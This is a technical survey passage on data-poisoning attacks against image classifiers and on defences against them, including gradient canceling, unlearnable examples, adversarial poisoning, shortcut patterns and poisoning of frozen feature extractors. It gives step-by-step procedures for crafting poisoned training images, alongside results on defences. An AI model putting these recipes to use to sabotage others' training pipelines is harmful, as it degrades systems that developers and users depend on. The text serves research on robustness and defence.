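With 3% poison, ResNet-18's accuracy fell 13.73 points, from 94.95% to 81.22%. This drop is about two and a half times that from the total-gradient attack, and more than four and a half times the poisoning ratio. An adapted version of the gradient-matching attack from *Witches' Brew*, which aligns the direction of the poison's gradient but not its length, lowered accuracy by 6.01 points.

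With more poison, the damage came closer to that of overwriting the weights. When ε equalled the tabulated threshold, ResNet-18 lost 19.98 points of accuracy, compared with 21.69 from overwriting. The figures for large ε do not show how much damage that much poison can do, because each attack aimed at one set of target weights, whose own accuracy roughly limits the damage. An attacker with as many poisoned examples as clean ones could aim at worse weights, although these tend to have higher thresholds.

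The ceiling isn't strict, either. With halved target parameters and ε = 100%, logistic regression on MNIST lost 79.55 points, more than the 70.87 it would have lost at the target, so training had evidently ended at different parameters.

Much of the improvement over the total-gradient attack seems to come from the choice of target. When Lu and colleagues instead targeted weights that the total-gradient attack had produced at ε = 100%, gradient canceling with 3% poison lowered the convolutional MNIST network's accuracy by only 0.98 points, compared with 9.55 points when it targeted the overwritten weights. The total-gradient attack with 3% poison did about as much damage as the weaker of these two results. Finding poison that produces given weights may therefore be easier than choosing effective target weights.

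Letting the attacker replace clean images instead of adding to them made almost no difference. At ε = 3%, the drop for the convolutional network was 9.62 points instead of 9.55. The replaced images were chosen at random, so this result is weak evidence about an attacker who removes the most useful clean images, as in the nasty-noise model.

### Normal pixel values and outlier removal

The MNIST results in the table above come from poisoned images with pixel values outside the range of the clean images. Someone who posts pictures for a scraper to collect can't do this, because an ordinary image file can't store a pixel darker than black. Lu and colleagues therefore also clipped the poisoned images to the normal range. They tested both versions against Sever, a defense that removes points with unusual gradients.

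| MNIST model | ε | Unclipped | Unclipped, with Sever | Clipped | Clipped, with Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3% | 22.79 | 12.81 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| Fully connected | 3% | 6.10 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 2.26 |
| Convolutional | 3% | 9.55 | 5.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 67.01 | 65.01 | 28.99 | 27.89 |
| Fully connected | 100% | 12.05 | 10.02 | 6.53 | 6.11 |
| Convolutional | 100% | 23.80 | 21.05 | 13.32 | 12.51 |

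(The first figure is 22.97 in the main results, and one of the two is probably a slip.)

Clipping removed roughly 40% to 50% of the damage at ε = 3%. For logistic regression with as much poison as clean data, it removed more than half. That fits the one-weight example, in which much of the poison's effect comes from large inputs. The image format imposes clipping without the developer having to add it as a defence, so the clipped figures are the better guide to what a real attacker could do.

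Sever helped much more against the unclipped images than against the clipped ones, presumably because extreme pixel values produce extreme gradients. It also helped less as ε grew. When half the training data is poison, the poison no longer looks unusual. Discarding the images with the most influence on the model, or training on randomly altered copies of the images, helped even less than Sever. In a test with less poison, a defence that splits the data among many separate models noticeably reduced the drops.

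Even with clipping and the Sever defence, the attack lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 4.36 points at ε = 3%, about four times the drop from the total-gradient attack with no defence. There are no clipped results for CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet, so the 13.73-point drop for ResNet-18 may overstate the damage possible with ordinary image files.

### What the threshold proves about networks

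The exact threshold holds for two-class linear models. With more classes, one poisoned point can have more influence, because the probability of a mistake is spread over more wrong labels. The cap on this influence rises from 0.28 for two classes to about 1.10 for ten and 3.15 for 200, which lowers the threshold.

Lu and colleagues nonetheless tabulate thresholds using the two-class value of 0.28, because they find that it better predicts when the attack succeeds. For ten classes, the tabulated thresholds are about four times the proven bound. The proven bound for the ResNet-18 target is therefore about 0.33, compared with the tabulated 1.29, and for the MNIST models it is between 0.25 and 0.63. For 200 classes the factor is about eleven, so the proven bound for ResNet-34 is only about 0.10.

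All of these bounds are still above 3%, so no attacker with a 3% budget can make training settle at any of the five targets, however good their optimisation. Yet gradient canceling with 3% poison lowered accuracy by 6 to 23 points. The attack could not reduce the gradient at the target to zero, but by shrinking it, the poison still changed the parameters that training ended at, and those parameters also performed poorly. A threshold far above the attacker's budget therefore doesn't assure a defender that accuracy will hold up.

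For networks, the condition is also necessary but not sufficient. It considers only the final layer's weights and one combination of their gradients, whereas the weights stop changing during training only if the gradient of every weight in every layer is zero. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and each one adds an equation. An attacker who adds 1,500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images can adjust only about 4.6 million pixel values, so making every gradient exactly zero would usually be impossible even if the threshold allowed it.

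A zero gradient also does not guarantee that training will arrive at the target. In logistic regression, any point with zero gradient is a minimum of the training loss, but a network's loss surface also has peaks and saddle points with zero gradient, and many separate minima. Training from random starting weights might never come near the minimum the attacker prepared. Lu and colleagues mention that a stricter definition could also require the target to be stable, but do not pursue it.

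The paper also reports what happens below the tabulated thresholds. With ε fixed at 100%, the attack aimed at a series of increasingly damaging MNIST targets. When a target's threshold was above the budget, the combined gradient stopped shrinking before it reached zero. This fits the theory, but a search that got stuck would look much the same. Even for logistic regression, the formula became less precise in higher dimensions, which the paper attributes to the attack's optimisation becoming harder.

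### An intrinsic barrier or weak attacks

In these results, each poisoned point can counteract only a limited amount of the clean data's influence on a classifier's weights, whereas an attacker who overwrites the weights doesn't have to counteract that influence at all. Limits on the inputs make it much harder to get around this constraint by shrinking the weights. On this reading, the small accuracy drops in earlier experiments partly reflect how training works, and better attack algorithms will increase them only to a limited extent.

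The same results also show that earlier attacks were under-optimised, as Lu and colleagues conclude. With the same 3% budget, gradient canceling did two to nine times as much damage to the networks as the total-gradient attack. Gradient canceling may also be far from optimal, since it uses targets that another method produced for a different purpose, and halving those targets made it stronger.

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) provides further evidence that poisoning attacks are weak. Its attacker sees the current weights and can add fresh poison to every training batch. The attacker cannot see the clean batch, but has similar data and uses it at each step to compute a harmful gradient, such as one that would increase the network's loss instead of reducing it. The attacker then adjusts the pixels of some images until they produce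 roughly that gradient. This technique, gradient inversion, comes from privacy attacks that reconstruct private training images from the gradients they produced.

A CIFAR-10 image has far fewer values to adjust than a network has weights, so an attacker who poisons images can only approximate most gradients. Bouaziz and colleagues found poisoned images less effective overall than sending harmful gradients directly. Even so, they report that poisoning as little as 1% of the training data can reduce a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing. In their strongest result, the poisoned images stay within the normal range of pixel values.

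This attacker is far more powerful than someone who posts images on the web. They might be a participant in a shared training scheme who submits new data throughout the run. The threshold doesn't apply to them, because it concerns a fixed dataset on which training can converge, and here the data changes at every step.

The experiment makes it less plausible that networks are robust to ordinary poisoning because images cannot produce gradients harmful enough to ruin them. An attacker who sees the weights at each step regains much of a test-time attacker's advantage and does comparable damage. Networks may be robust to ordinary poisoning largely because the attacker has to commit to one set of images before training starts, and the clean data counteracts their effect.

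The second protection weakens as the poisoned share grows. At λ = 1, where the attacker controls every training item, the clean term drops out of the balance. Lu and colleagues point out that this is the setting for unlearnable examples.

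## Small changes to every training image

Researchers usually make unlearnable examples by perturbing every training image while keeping the labels correct. Each pixel may change by at most η = 8/255, the same limit as in test-time attacks. Several methods still reduce a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images from about 95% to below 20%, and one reduces it to about 6%, which is worse than random guessing.

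The person who alters the data is often its owner, so some papers call the scraper the attacker. Here, "attacker" always means whoever alters the data.

### Noise that makes training images too easy

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, ran the test-time attack in reverse, looking for changes that lower the loss on each training image. Their reasoning was that an image with almost no loss gives training almost nothing to correct. They call the result error-minimising noise, and the problem they solve is

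$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \eta}\ \ell(w;\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Both minimisations lower the same loss, which makes this much easier than the usual poisoning problem, where the attacker and the victim want opposite things. The method runs as follows on CIFAR-10:

1. Start with an untrained ResNet-18.
2. Train it for ten steps on the images with their current noise.
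3. Freeze the weights. For each image, take 20 steps of projected gradient descent, each moving the pixels by η/10 in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy training images.

The network trains only briefly between noise updates, so the noise can lower the loss before the network has learned much about the objects. The whole procedure takes about 60% as long as an ordinary training run.

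A new ResNet-18 trained on the noisy images scored 19.93% on clean test images, compared with 94.77% after clean training. The noise also lowered the accuracy of other networks, although VGG-11, an older convolutional network, still reached 29.00%. A version that takes less computation adds the same faint noise to every image in a class, such as all the cats, and reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 16.42%.

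### Adversarial examples as training data

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, raised the loss instead. Their attack, adversarial poisoning, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the clean images and freeze its weights.
2. Run 250 steps of projected gradient descent on each training image, as in a test-time attack on that network. The attacker can aim for any wrong label, or for a fixed wrong class, such as cat for every dog.
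3. Publish the perturbed images with their original labels.

A new ResNet-18 trained on these images had 6.25% accuracy on clean test images when the attack aimed for any wrong label, and 7.25% when it aimed for fixed wrong classes. With a bound of 4/255, the figures were 40.14% and 23.79%. This choice mattered much more on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. At 8/255, accuracy fell from 66.56% to 36.63% when the attack aimed for any wrong label, and to 1.45% when it aimed for fixed wrong classes. Fowl and colleagues suspect that aiming for any wrong label pushes most ImageNet pictures towards a few classes, which makes the perturbations less useful for telling labels apart.

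Accuracy below 10% means the network has learned something systematically wrong. When the attacker perturbs dog images towards the cat class but keeps the label "dog", the network learns to associate faint cat patterns with that label. It then labels clean cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues found this kind of swap across the classes. When they retrained on the same images with the labels that the attacker's network gave them, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. This supports Ilyas and colleagues' view that adversarial perturbations contain real information about the wrong class.

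The trained network fitted 99.99% of the perturbed training images but classified only 6.16% of the clean originals correctly. Each original differs from its perturbed version by at most 8/255 per pixel, so the clean originals were adversarial examples for this network.

Huang and colleagues had reported that perturbations of this kind do not stop a network from learning when each image gets its own perturbation. They used 20 gradient steps, whereas Fowl and colleagues used 250 and included training's random crops and flips when computing the perturbations. These differences may explain why their results disagree.

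### The shortcut explanation

Perturbations that lower the loss and perturbations that raise it both ruin the trained network. To find what they have in common, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, trained a linear classifier to predict the labels from the perturbations alone. It fitted the error-minimising noise perfectly and the two kinds of adversarial perturbation with 91.5% and 100% accuracy. A linear classifier trained on the clean images reached only 49.9%. The perturbations therefore contain a simple cue to the label, and Yu and colleagues argue that the network learns this shortcut instead of learning to recognise the object.

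The arithmetic of test-time attacks also shows why such a faint pattern can be a strong cue. Suppose an attacker adds the same pattern of +8/255 and −8/255 to the 3,072 values of every cat image. A linear score whose weights are ±0.01, with signs matching the pattern, then rises by about 0.96. The earlier rough estimate of the score's standard deviation across images was 0.16. A threshold halfway between the average scores with and without the pattern would be about three standard deviations from each, so it would almost always detect the pattern.

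Once a network can classify the training images from the cue, it learns little else from them. In logistic regression, a training point's gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^s), where s is its score for the correct label. At s = 6 this factor is about 0.0025, so a point that is already classified confidently from the cue has almost no further influence on the weights. Clean test images lack the cue, which leaves the network with little to classify them by.

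Yu and colleagues tested the idea by making shortcuts without a model or any images. They picked a random corner of a hypercube for each class, scattered points around it, and turned each point into a faint picture made of 8-by-8 blocks. Adding these pictures to the training images, with a root-mean-square change of up to 6/255, reduced ResNet-18's test accuracy to 13.54%. The patterns took less than three seconds to make, while the other two attacks took about an hour. The blocks are necessary because finer patterns do not survive random cropping and flipping.

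In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested an even simpler perturbation, one random pattern for each class. The table compares it with the other perturbations of the full CIFAR-10 training set.

| Perturbation | ResNet-18's clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 95% |
| Random noise, different for each image | 90.52% |
| Error-minimising noise, different for each image | 19.93% |
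| Error-minimising noise, one pattern per class | 16.42% |
| Yu and colleagues' block patterns | 13.54% |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 10.03% |
| Adversarial, fixed wrong class | 7.25% |
| Adversarial, any wrong class | 6.25% |

Random noise does little harm when each image has its own, but it ruins the network when all images of a class share the same noise. The noise is similar in size in both cases, so the harm probably comes from its link to the label.

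Huang and colleagues also tested whether a network uses such a cue. They added the pattern for a randomly chosen wrong class to a clean test image and checked whether the network predicted that class. When at least 80% of the training images had carried their error-minimising noise, the pattern in effect acted as a backdoor trigger, making the network predict the chosen class about three-quarters of the time or more. With adversarial patterns, 20% was enough.

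### What the shortcut explanation leaves out

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found a counterexample to Yu and colleagues' suggestion that the cue has to be linear. The counterexample, autoregressive perturbations, follows a rule that generates each pixel's value from its neighbours' values. A linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of these perturbations, a smaller share than of the clean images, yet a ResNet-18 trained on images with the perturbations reached only 13.77% accuracy. A small two-layer convolutional network can classify the perturbations, so the cue is still simple for a convolutional network to learn.

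Networks trained on such data also learn something about the objects. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on perturbed data, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. They took the best result from any stage of the original training:

- For adversarial poisoning, accuracy reached 69.99%. The same procedure on a network with random weights gave only 35.97%.
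- For one random pattern per class, it reached 66.79%, but only with weights saved early in training. The useful features appeared in the first few passes and later training damaged them.
- For error-minimising noise, it reached 39.56%, or 34.09% with one pattern per class, so these networks had learned little or nothing useful.

The first two results are a problem for anyone who wants to keep all information about their pictures out of a model, but they matter less to a company that only wants an accurate classifier. In Fowl and colleagues' experiments, a network trained from scratch on about 5,000 clean images reached 82.30% accuracy, well above the best result with reused features.

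### When some of the images are clean

A scraper is unlikely to collect only perturbed images. Huang et al. and Fowl et al. therefore each perturbed a random part of CIFAR-10, then trained one network on the whole dataset and another on only the clean images. The table gives the networks' percentage accuracy on clean test images, with error-minimising noise in the first pair of columns and adversarial poisoning in the second.

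| Perturbed share | Huang: all images | Huang: clean part only | Fowl: all images | Fowl: clean part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38 | 93.75 | 93.65 | 93.90 |
| 40% | 93.10 | 92.56 | – | – |
| 50% | – | – | 92.20 | 92.48 |
| 60% | 91.90 | 89.77 | – | – |
| 80% | 86.85 | 84.30 | 88.23 | 87.90 |
| 90% | – | – | 85.34 | 82.30 |
| 100% | 19.93 | – | 6.25 | – |

The error-minimising noise lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points when it was added to 80% of the images, and by another 67 when it was added to the rest. Almost all of the attack's effect therefore depends on leaving hardly any images clean.

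When only part of the training set was perturbed, a network trained on all of it did about as well as one trained on the clean part alone, so most of the accuracy loss comes from having fewer usable images. Including the perturbed images rarely did further harm. In these CIFAR-10 tests, it lowered accuracy by at most 0.28 points and sometimes raised it by two or three. Yu and colleagues found similar results with their block patterns. The largest drop was on ImageNet with half the images perturbed, where including them lowered accuracy from 62.79% to 61.20%.

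Clean images probably protect the network because the cue doesn't help it classify them. Their loss stays high until the network learns to recognise the object, so they keep a strong influence on the weights. The perturbed images also show correctly labelled objects, so what the network learns from the clean images helps it fit the perturbed ones too.

A data owner can still count this as a success, since the perturbed images contribute little to the model, but it is a poor result for a saboteur. When Lu and colleagues added as many crafted images as there were clean ones, gradient canceling lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 18.33 points. Perturbing half of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The set-ups differ, because gradient canceling left all the clean images in place and its crafted images did not have to stay within 8/255 of real ones.

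These results narrow down the possible reasons for the contrast with test-time attacks. Changes of 8/255 are enough to ruin a network if they cover the whole dataset and agree with the labels, so training does not simply average small changes away. Computation is also hardly an obstacle when the attacker can change every image, because the attack does not require differentiating through a training run. Fowl and colleagues needed only one trained network and a standard test-time attack, and Yu and colleagues needed no network at all.

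It is less clear how much damage small changes could do when only some of the training images are perturbed. None of these three methods tries to counteract the gradients of the clean images. A method that did so might do more harm when half the images are perturbed, although the clean images would still limit the harm.

An attacker who can perturb only part of the data does much more damage by perturbing every image of one class than by perturbing random images from all classes. Yu and colleagues added error-minimising noise to every training image of one CIFAR-10 class and measured 2.4% accuracy on that class and 94.6% on the others. This lowered overall accuracy by about 9 points, whereas adding the noise to a random 20% of all images lowered it by less than 1 point.

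The same approach can protect individual people from face recognition. Huang and colleagues perturbed the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset. A network trained on the whole set recognised clean photographs of those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. With Fowl and colleagues' perturbations, the rate for the protected people fell to 8%.

### Removing the perturbations

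A scraper can also try to disrupt the cue during training. The table gives the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with various defences on CIFAR-10 with every training image perturbed. Cutout blanks out part of each image, CutMix pastes in part of another image, and Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels.

| Defence | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial poisoning, fixed wrong class |
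|---|---|---|
| None | 19.93% | 7.25% |
| Cutout | 19.30% | 8.11% |
| CutMix | 22.40% | 10.09% |
| Mixup | 58.51% | 15.86% |
| Automatically chosen augmentations | 42.70% | – |
| Gaussian smoothing | – | 11.94% |
| Clipped and noisy gradients | – | 24.61% |
| Adversarial training | about 85% | 83.01% |

Adversarial training is by far the best of these defenses because the original photograph lies within 8/255 of its perturbed version. A network that learns to classify everything within that distance of the perturbed image correctly must therefore also classify the original correctly. The training procedure can also erase any cue of at most 8/255, which makes such cues unreliable.

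Most of the remaining loss in accuracy comes from the defence itself. Using adversarial training, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got 87.16% accuracy with clean CIFAR-10 training data, 85.64% with data containing error-minimising noise and 85.32% with data containing adversarial poisoning. The loss from the defence could still deter a scraper. Fowl and colleagues cite a fall in accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91% for a network adversarially trained on clean ImageNet data. More recent defended models lose less, according to Bunzel's comparisons.

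Adversarial training can fail against changes larger than the defender's bound. When Huang and colleagues increased their noise to 24/255 but kept the defender's bound at 8/255, accuracy fell to 79%. The one-pixel shortcut method changes a single pixel in every image of a class by any amount. A network adversarially trained on that data reached only 11.77% accuracy.

If the cue is linear, there is a much cheaper defence. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the perturbed images, which gave one set of 3,072 weights for each of the ten classes. With Q for a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those ten directions, they replaced each image x by

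$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x$$

Removing the part of the image that the linear classifier can use leaves 3,062 of the 3,072 dimensions. This raised accuracy from 14.49% to 89.98% on data with one error-minimising pattern per class, and from 15.35% to 87.94% on data with the one-pixel shortcut. It barely helped against adversarial poisoning (14.74% accuracy) or autoregressive perturbations (13.03%). A pattern shared across a class is therefore poor protection, although it is the easiest kind to make.

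Compressing the images can also discard faint detail. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (Huang, Styborski and colleagues, 2024) reports that Liu and colleagues' compression method, Image Shortcut Squeezing, does about as well as adversarial training.

### Images that cannot change after publication

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) object in principle to protecting photographs this way. Like any poisoner, someone who publishes a perturbed photograph has to choose the perturbation before the scraper trains a model on it. The scraper can keep the photograph until a training method that resists the perturbation appears, so the perturbation would have to work against every future model.

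One study tested two public tools for protecting photographs, Fawkes and LowKey, on pictures of 530 celebrities. The recognition systems compared faces using features from an already trained network, rather than training a classifier from scratch. Against one such network, the tools raised the error rate for protected people from 8% to between 55% and 77%.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then ran the tools on other people's photographs and fine-tuned the network to recognise both the original and altered versions. The error rate for protected people fell to that of the average person. A scraper could also wait for a newer face-recognition model. Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against one published in March 2021. Updating Fawkes didn't protect pictures already altered with the old version. The new version gave a 100% error rate against one network, but only 6% when half of a person's pictures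 had the old perturbations.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that a company can run its most accurate model first and use a more robust one only when the first model's confidence is low. They found that this caused no loss of accuracy on clean pictures, which answers the objection that few companies would accept a less accurate model to deal with a few people's perturbed pictures. A tool could also use a secret random element for each user, which might stop scrapers from training on its output. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call designing such a tool an open problem and point out that it would not stop a scraper from waiting.

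A more modest defence of these tools is that delay has some value. The argument is weak for faces, which change slowly, and somewhat better for pictures that are useful only briefly. Many people also already have unprotected photographs online, and even one clean picture greatly weakened the tools.

Other researchers have tried to anticipate the scraper's defences. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) presents noise that minimises the loss after adversarial training has altered the image. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues later used adversarial training with different settings on this data and reached 87.07% accuracy, about what they got on clean data.

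Huang, Styborski and colleagues address another weakness of earlier perturbations, most of which had little effect on self-supervised learning. This kind of learning first trains a network without labels, by making its features agree for differently cropped or recoloured copies of an image. Cropping and recolouring presumably disrupt the cue. Among attacks designed for ordinary training, the exception was a method that blurs the images in each class with a random filter specific to that class. Networks trained on these images still reached about 70% accuracy, and stronger filters visibly blurred the pictures.

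Their new attack applies such a filter and then a second one, fitted by least squares to restore the original pixels. The small errors that remain differ from class to class, and the pictures look sharper than with the first filter alone. Huang, Styborski and colleagues report that the attack beat eight earlier ones in both kinds of training and against five defences, including adversarial training and compression. All five defences already existed when they designed the attack, so these results do not address the objection that a scraper can keep the images and wait for a better defence.

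## Poisoning a classifier built on a pre-trained network

Many developers build an image classifier by downloading a network that someone else has trained, freezing its weights, and training only a new final layer on their own labelled images. The frozen part, called a feature extractor, turns each image into a list of numbers, and the new layer is a linear classifier that takes those numbers as input. Amazon's SageMaker service trains image classifiers this way, according to Suya and colleagues.

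This arrangement also helps explain why networks resist poisoning better than linear models. Gradient canceling did much more damage to logistic regression on MNIST than to the two networks, even though each network also ends in a linear layer. Learned features may make that layer hard to poison, or the layer may be as fragile as any other linear model, with the network in front of it making it hard to find images that exploit the weakness. With a frozen extractor, researchers can test these explanations by poisoning the layer with made-up features and then with actual images.

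*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests such poisoning on CIFAR-10 in two settings. In the same-dataset setting, a ResNet-18 had learned 512 features from the CIFAR-10 images without their labels, and the new layer reached 89.71% accuracy on clean data. In the transfer setting, a larger ResNet-50 had learned 2,048 features from unlabelled ImageNet images, and the new layer reached 93.03%. The attacker knows the clean training data, the extractor's weights and the training procedure, but can only add images to the new layer's training data.

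### What freezing the extractor changes

Write f(x) for the features of an image x, p for the probabilities that the linear layer gives to the classes, and y for a list with 1 at the image's label and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's weights W is

$$\nabla_W\, \ell = f(x)\,(p-y)^{\top}$$

A poisoned image can therefore affect training only through its features and its label. Gradient canceling works as before, but it has far fewer gradients to cancel. The layer trained on top of the ResNet-18 has about 5,000 weights, while the attacker can adjust 4.6 million pixel values across 1,500 CIFAR-10 images. When the victim trains the whole network, the weights outnumber the pixel values.

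Training the layer is also a convex problem, so if the gradients cancel at the target parameters, those parameters minimise the training loss. Lu points out that the exact threshold for linear models also applies to a fixed extractor, with features in place of inputs. This assumes that the attacker can produce any features, but an attacker who has to submit images may be unable to.

### From poisoned features to poisoned images

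The simpler attack adjusts the pixels directly, using gradient canceling or the total-gradient method. To keep the poison looking normal, Lu, Yang and colleagues clipped the pixels to the range of the clean images and penalised the distance between each poisoned image and the clean image it started from.

Their other attack splits the problem into three steps:

1. Overwrite the linear layer's weights to get damaging target parameters.
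2. Treat the clean images' features as the dataset, and use gradient canceling to find poisoned features that would lead training to the target.
3. For each poisoned feature list z, look for a normal-looking image that produces it.

The first two steps work almost perfectly. Adding the poisoned features directly at ε = 3% lowered accuracy about as much as overwriting the layer did, by 36.61 points in the same-dataset setting and 43.02 in the transfer setting. In the same-dataset setting, the poisoned features were only slightly larger than normal ones. The linear layer is therefore very fragile, even though its inputs are learned features.

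The attack loses most of its power in the third step. One approach trains a second network, called a decoder, to turn features back into images. A plain decoder gave poor reconstructions, possibly because the extractor had discarded much of the detail. Adding connections that feed intermediate results from a clean image into the decoder made its output sharp. However, the output then depended mostly on the clean image, and its features stayed far from the intended ones.

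The second approach, feature matching, adjusts the pixels of a clean image x to get a poisoned image x′ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|f(x')-z\|^2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\|x'-x\|^2$$

A larger β keeps the poisoned image closer to the original, which is the training image whose features are nearest to z. The poisoned image keeps the original's label. This may weaken the attack, because the attacker might have chosen z in step 2 to go with a different label.

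Lu and colleagues find it surprising that this step is so hard, since test-time attacks easily alter a network's features with tiny changes to the pixels. Part of the reason may be that a test-time attack succeeds anywhere on the wrong side of a decision boundary, whereas feature matching has to get close to one point in a space of 512 or 2,048 dimensions. There may also be no normal image at that point, because step 2 chooses the features without checking whether one exists.

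Targeted poisoning avoids this last problem because the features to be matched come from a real image. Feature matching is based on a 2018 attack by Shafahi and colleagues, in which the poisoned image imitates the features of the one test image that the attacker wants misclassified. They found the attack more effective against a frozen extractor than against a network trained end to end.

### Results at different poisoning ratios

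The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points. "Constrained" means the attack used the clipping and distance penalty described above, and feature matching used β = 0.25.

| Setting | Attack | ε = 3% | ε = 10% | ε = 50% | ε = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | Gradient canceling, unconstrained | 29.54 | 36.06 | 36.56 | 36.56 |
| Same dataset | Gradient canceling, constrained | 2.50 | 2.66 | 9.41 | 14.38 |
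| Same dataset | Total gradient, constrained | 2.19 | 2.26 | 6.04 | 11.05 |
| Same dataset | Decoder | 4.22 | 5.10 | 11.06 | 17.46 |
| Same dataset | Feature matching | 6.30 | 7.38 | 13.56 | 20.54 |
| Transfer | Gradient canceling, unconstrained | 39.35 | 40.19 | 42.99 | 43.55 |
| Transfer | Gradient canceling, constrained | 4.40 | 5.59 | 13.51 | 16.98 |
| Transfer | Total gradient, constrained | 3.32 | 3.59 | 7.78 | 13.06 |
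| Transfer | Decoder | 5.11 | 6.07 | 13.76 | 18.97 |
| Transfer | Feature matching, before removing abnormal images | 21.53 | 27.99 | 35.10 | 42.34 |

The 29.54-point drop came from images with no recognisable content, whose pixel values were about 100 times larger than normal. When the images had to look normal, the same attack caused a drop of only 2.50 points. Feature matching increased the drop to 6.30 points with pixel values in the normal range. A weaker penalty (β = 0.05) increased it to 14.37 points, but a person could easily spot the altered images, and their pixel values were about 5.5 times the normal range.

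The 21.53-point drop in the transfer setting is misleading, because 181 of the 1,500 poisoned images had abnormally large pixel values. Without those images the drop was 7.21 points, so about two-thirds of the damage depended on a group less than 0.4% the size of the clean training set. These images probably acted like the distant point in the one-weight regression. With β = 0.1, removing 274 abnormal images reduced the drop from 33.45 to 6.65 points. An ordinary image file can't store such large pixel values, so the lower figures are more realistic. The transfer figures for feature matching at higher ε probably also overstate the danger.

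The linear layer is protected because attackers can't find normal-looking images with sufficiently harmful features, not because learned features make it robust. These experiments don't show whether such images are rare or just hard to find. The improvement from 2.50 to 6.30 points suggests that attackers fail at least partly because the search is hard, since feature matching also keeps its images close to clean ones.

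Lu, Yang and colleagues also conclude that normal-looking poison is harder to build against a frozen extractor than against end-to-end training. The constraints reduced their attack's damage by 27 points at ε = 3%, compared with about 10 in the earlier experiments on whole models. That comparison is weak because the earlier figures are for MNIST, with clipping but no distance penalty.

### Domain shift and other extractors

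Every attack that Lu, Yang and colleagues ran in both settings did more damage in the transfer setting. They suggest that domain shift, a difference between the new images and those the extractor learned from, could be a large factor. But the two settings also use different networks and pre-training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate domain shift.

They then tried other extractors and datasets, and the table below compares the accuracy drops at ε = 3%. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures to their captions. PatchCamelyon consists of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, and the classifier has to identify which ones contain metastatic cancer. The drops for feature matching were measured after removing abnormal images, except in the first row, where the images were already in the normal range.

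| Training images for the new layer | Extractor | Clean accuracy | Gradient canceling, constrained | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, from CIFAR-10 | 89.71% | 2.50 | 6.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, from ImageNet | 93.03% | 4.40 | 7.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, from ImageNet | 98.90% | 4.28 | 6.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, from CLIP | 92.30% | 4.39 | 7.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, from ImageNet | 79.90% | 3.29 | 6.69 |
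| PatchCamelyon | ResNet-50, from ImageNet | 79.12% | 11.03 | 15.33 |

Suya and colleagues propose better features as one way to make linear models harder to poison. The vision transformer results give this idea little support. Its features allow a much more accurate classifier than the ResNet-50's, but the drop in accuracy from poisoning was less than one percentage point smaller. Relative to the clean error rate, the damage was much worse, with errors rising from 1.10% to 7.43% of test images. However, accuracy is only a rough guide to how well features separate the classes, so the idea may still be right.

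The medical images were by far the easiest to poison. With 150 poisoned images, accuracy fell from 79.12% to 63.79%. Lu concludes in his thesis that drastic domain shifts can make models significantly more vulnerable. The CIFAR-100 classifier had about the same clean accuracy but lost less than half as much, so low clean accuracy doesn't explain the result.

But the PatchCamelyon experiment had only two classes and used only 5,000 training images, compared with 50,000 for each CIFAR dataset. Earlier attacks did more damage to small training sets at the same ε. Training on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images would help separate the effects of domain shift and dataset size. Either way, the result is worrying for medical classifiers, since developers who rely on pre-trained networks often have little data of their own.

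### Small changes to every image

Pre-training gives more protection against error-minimising noise, the faint perturbations that make training images too easy to fit. Lu, Yang and colleagues perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image and compared three ways of training, with these accuracy drops:

| How the network is trained | ResNet-18 (same dataset) | ResNet-50 (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, from random weights | 74.84 | 75.53 |
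| All layers, from pre-trained weights | 26.43 | 29.04 |
| Linear layer only, extractor frozen | 7.55 | 7.88 |

With a frozen extractor, perturbing the whole training set did about as much damage as adding 3% poisoned data made by feature matching. One possible reason is that the network can't learn new features that respond to the noise. The noise also lowers the loss, and with fixed features, an easy way to do that is to make each image's extracted features more typical of its class. The linear layer could then still learn roughly the right rule.

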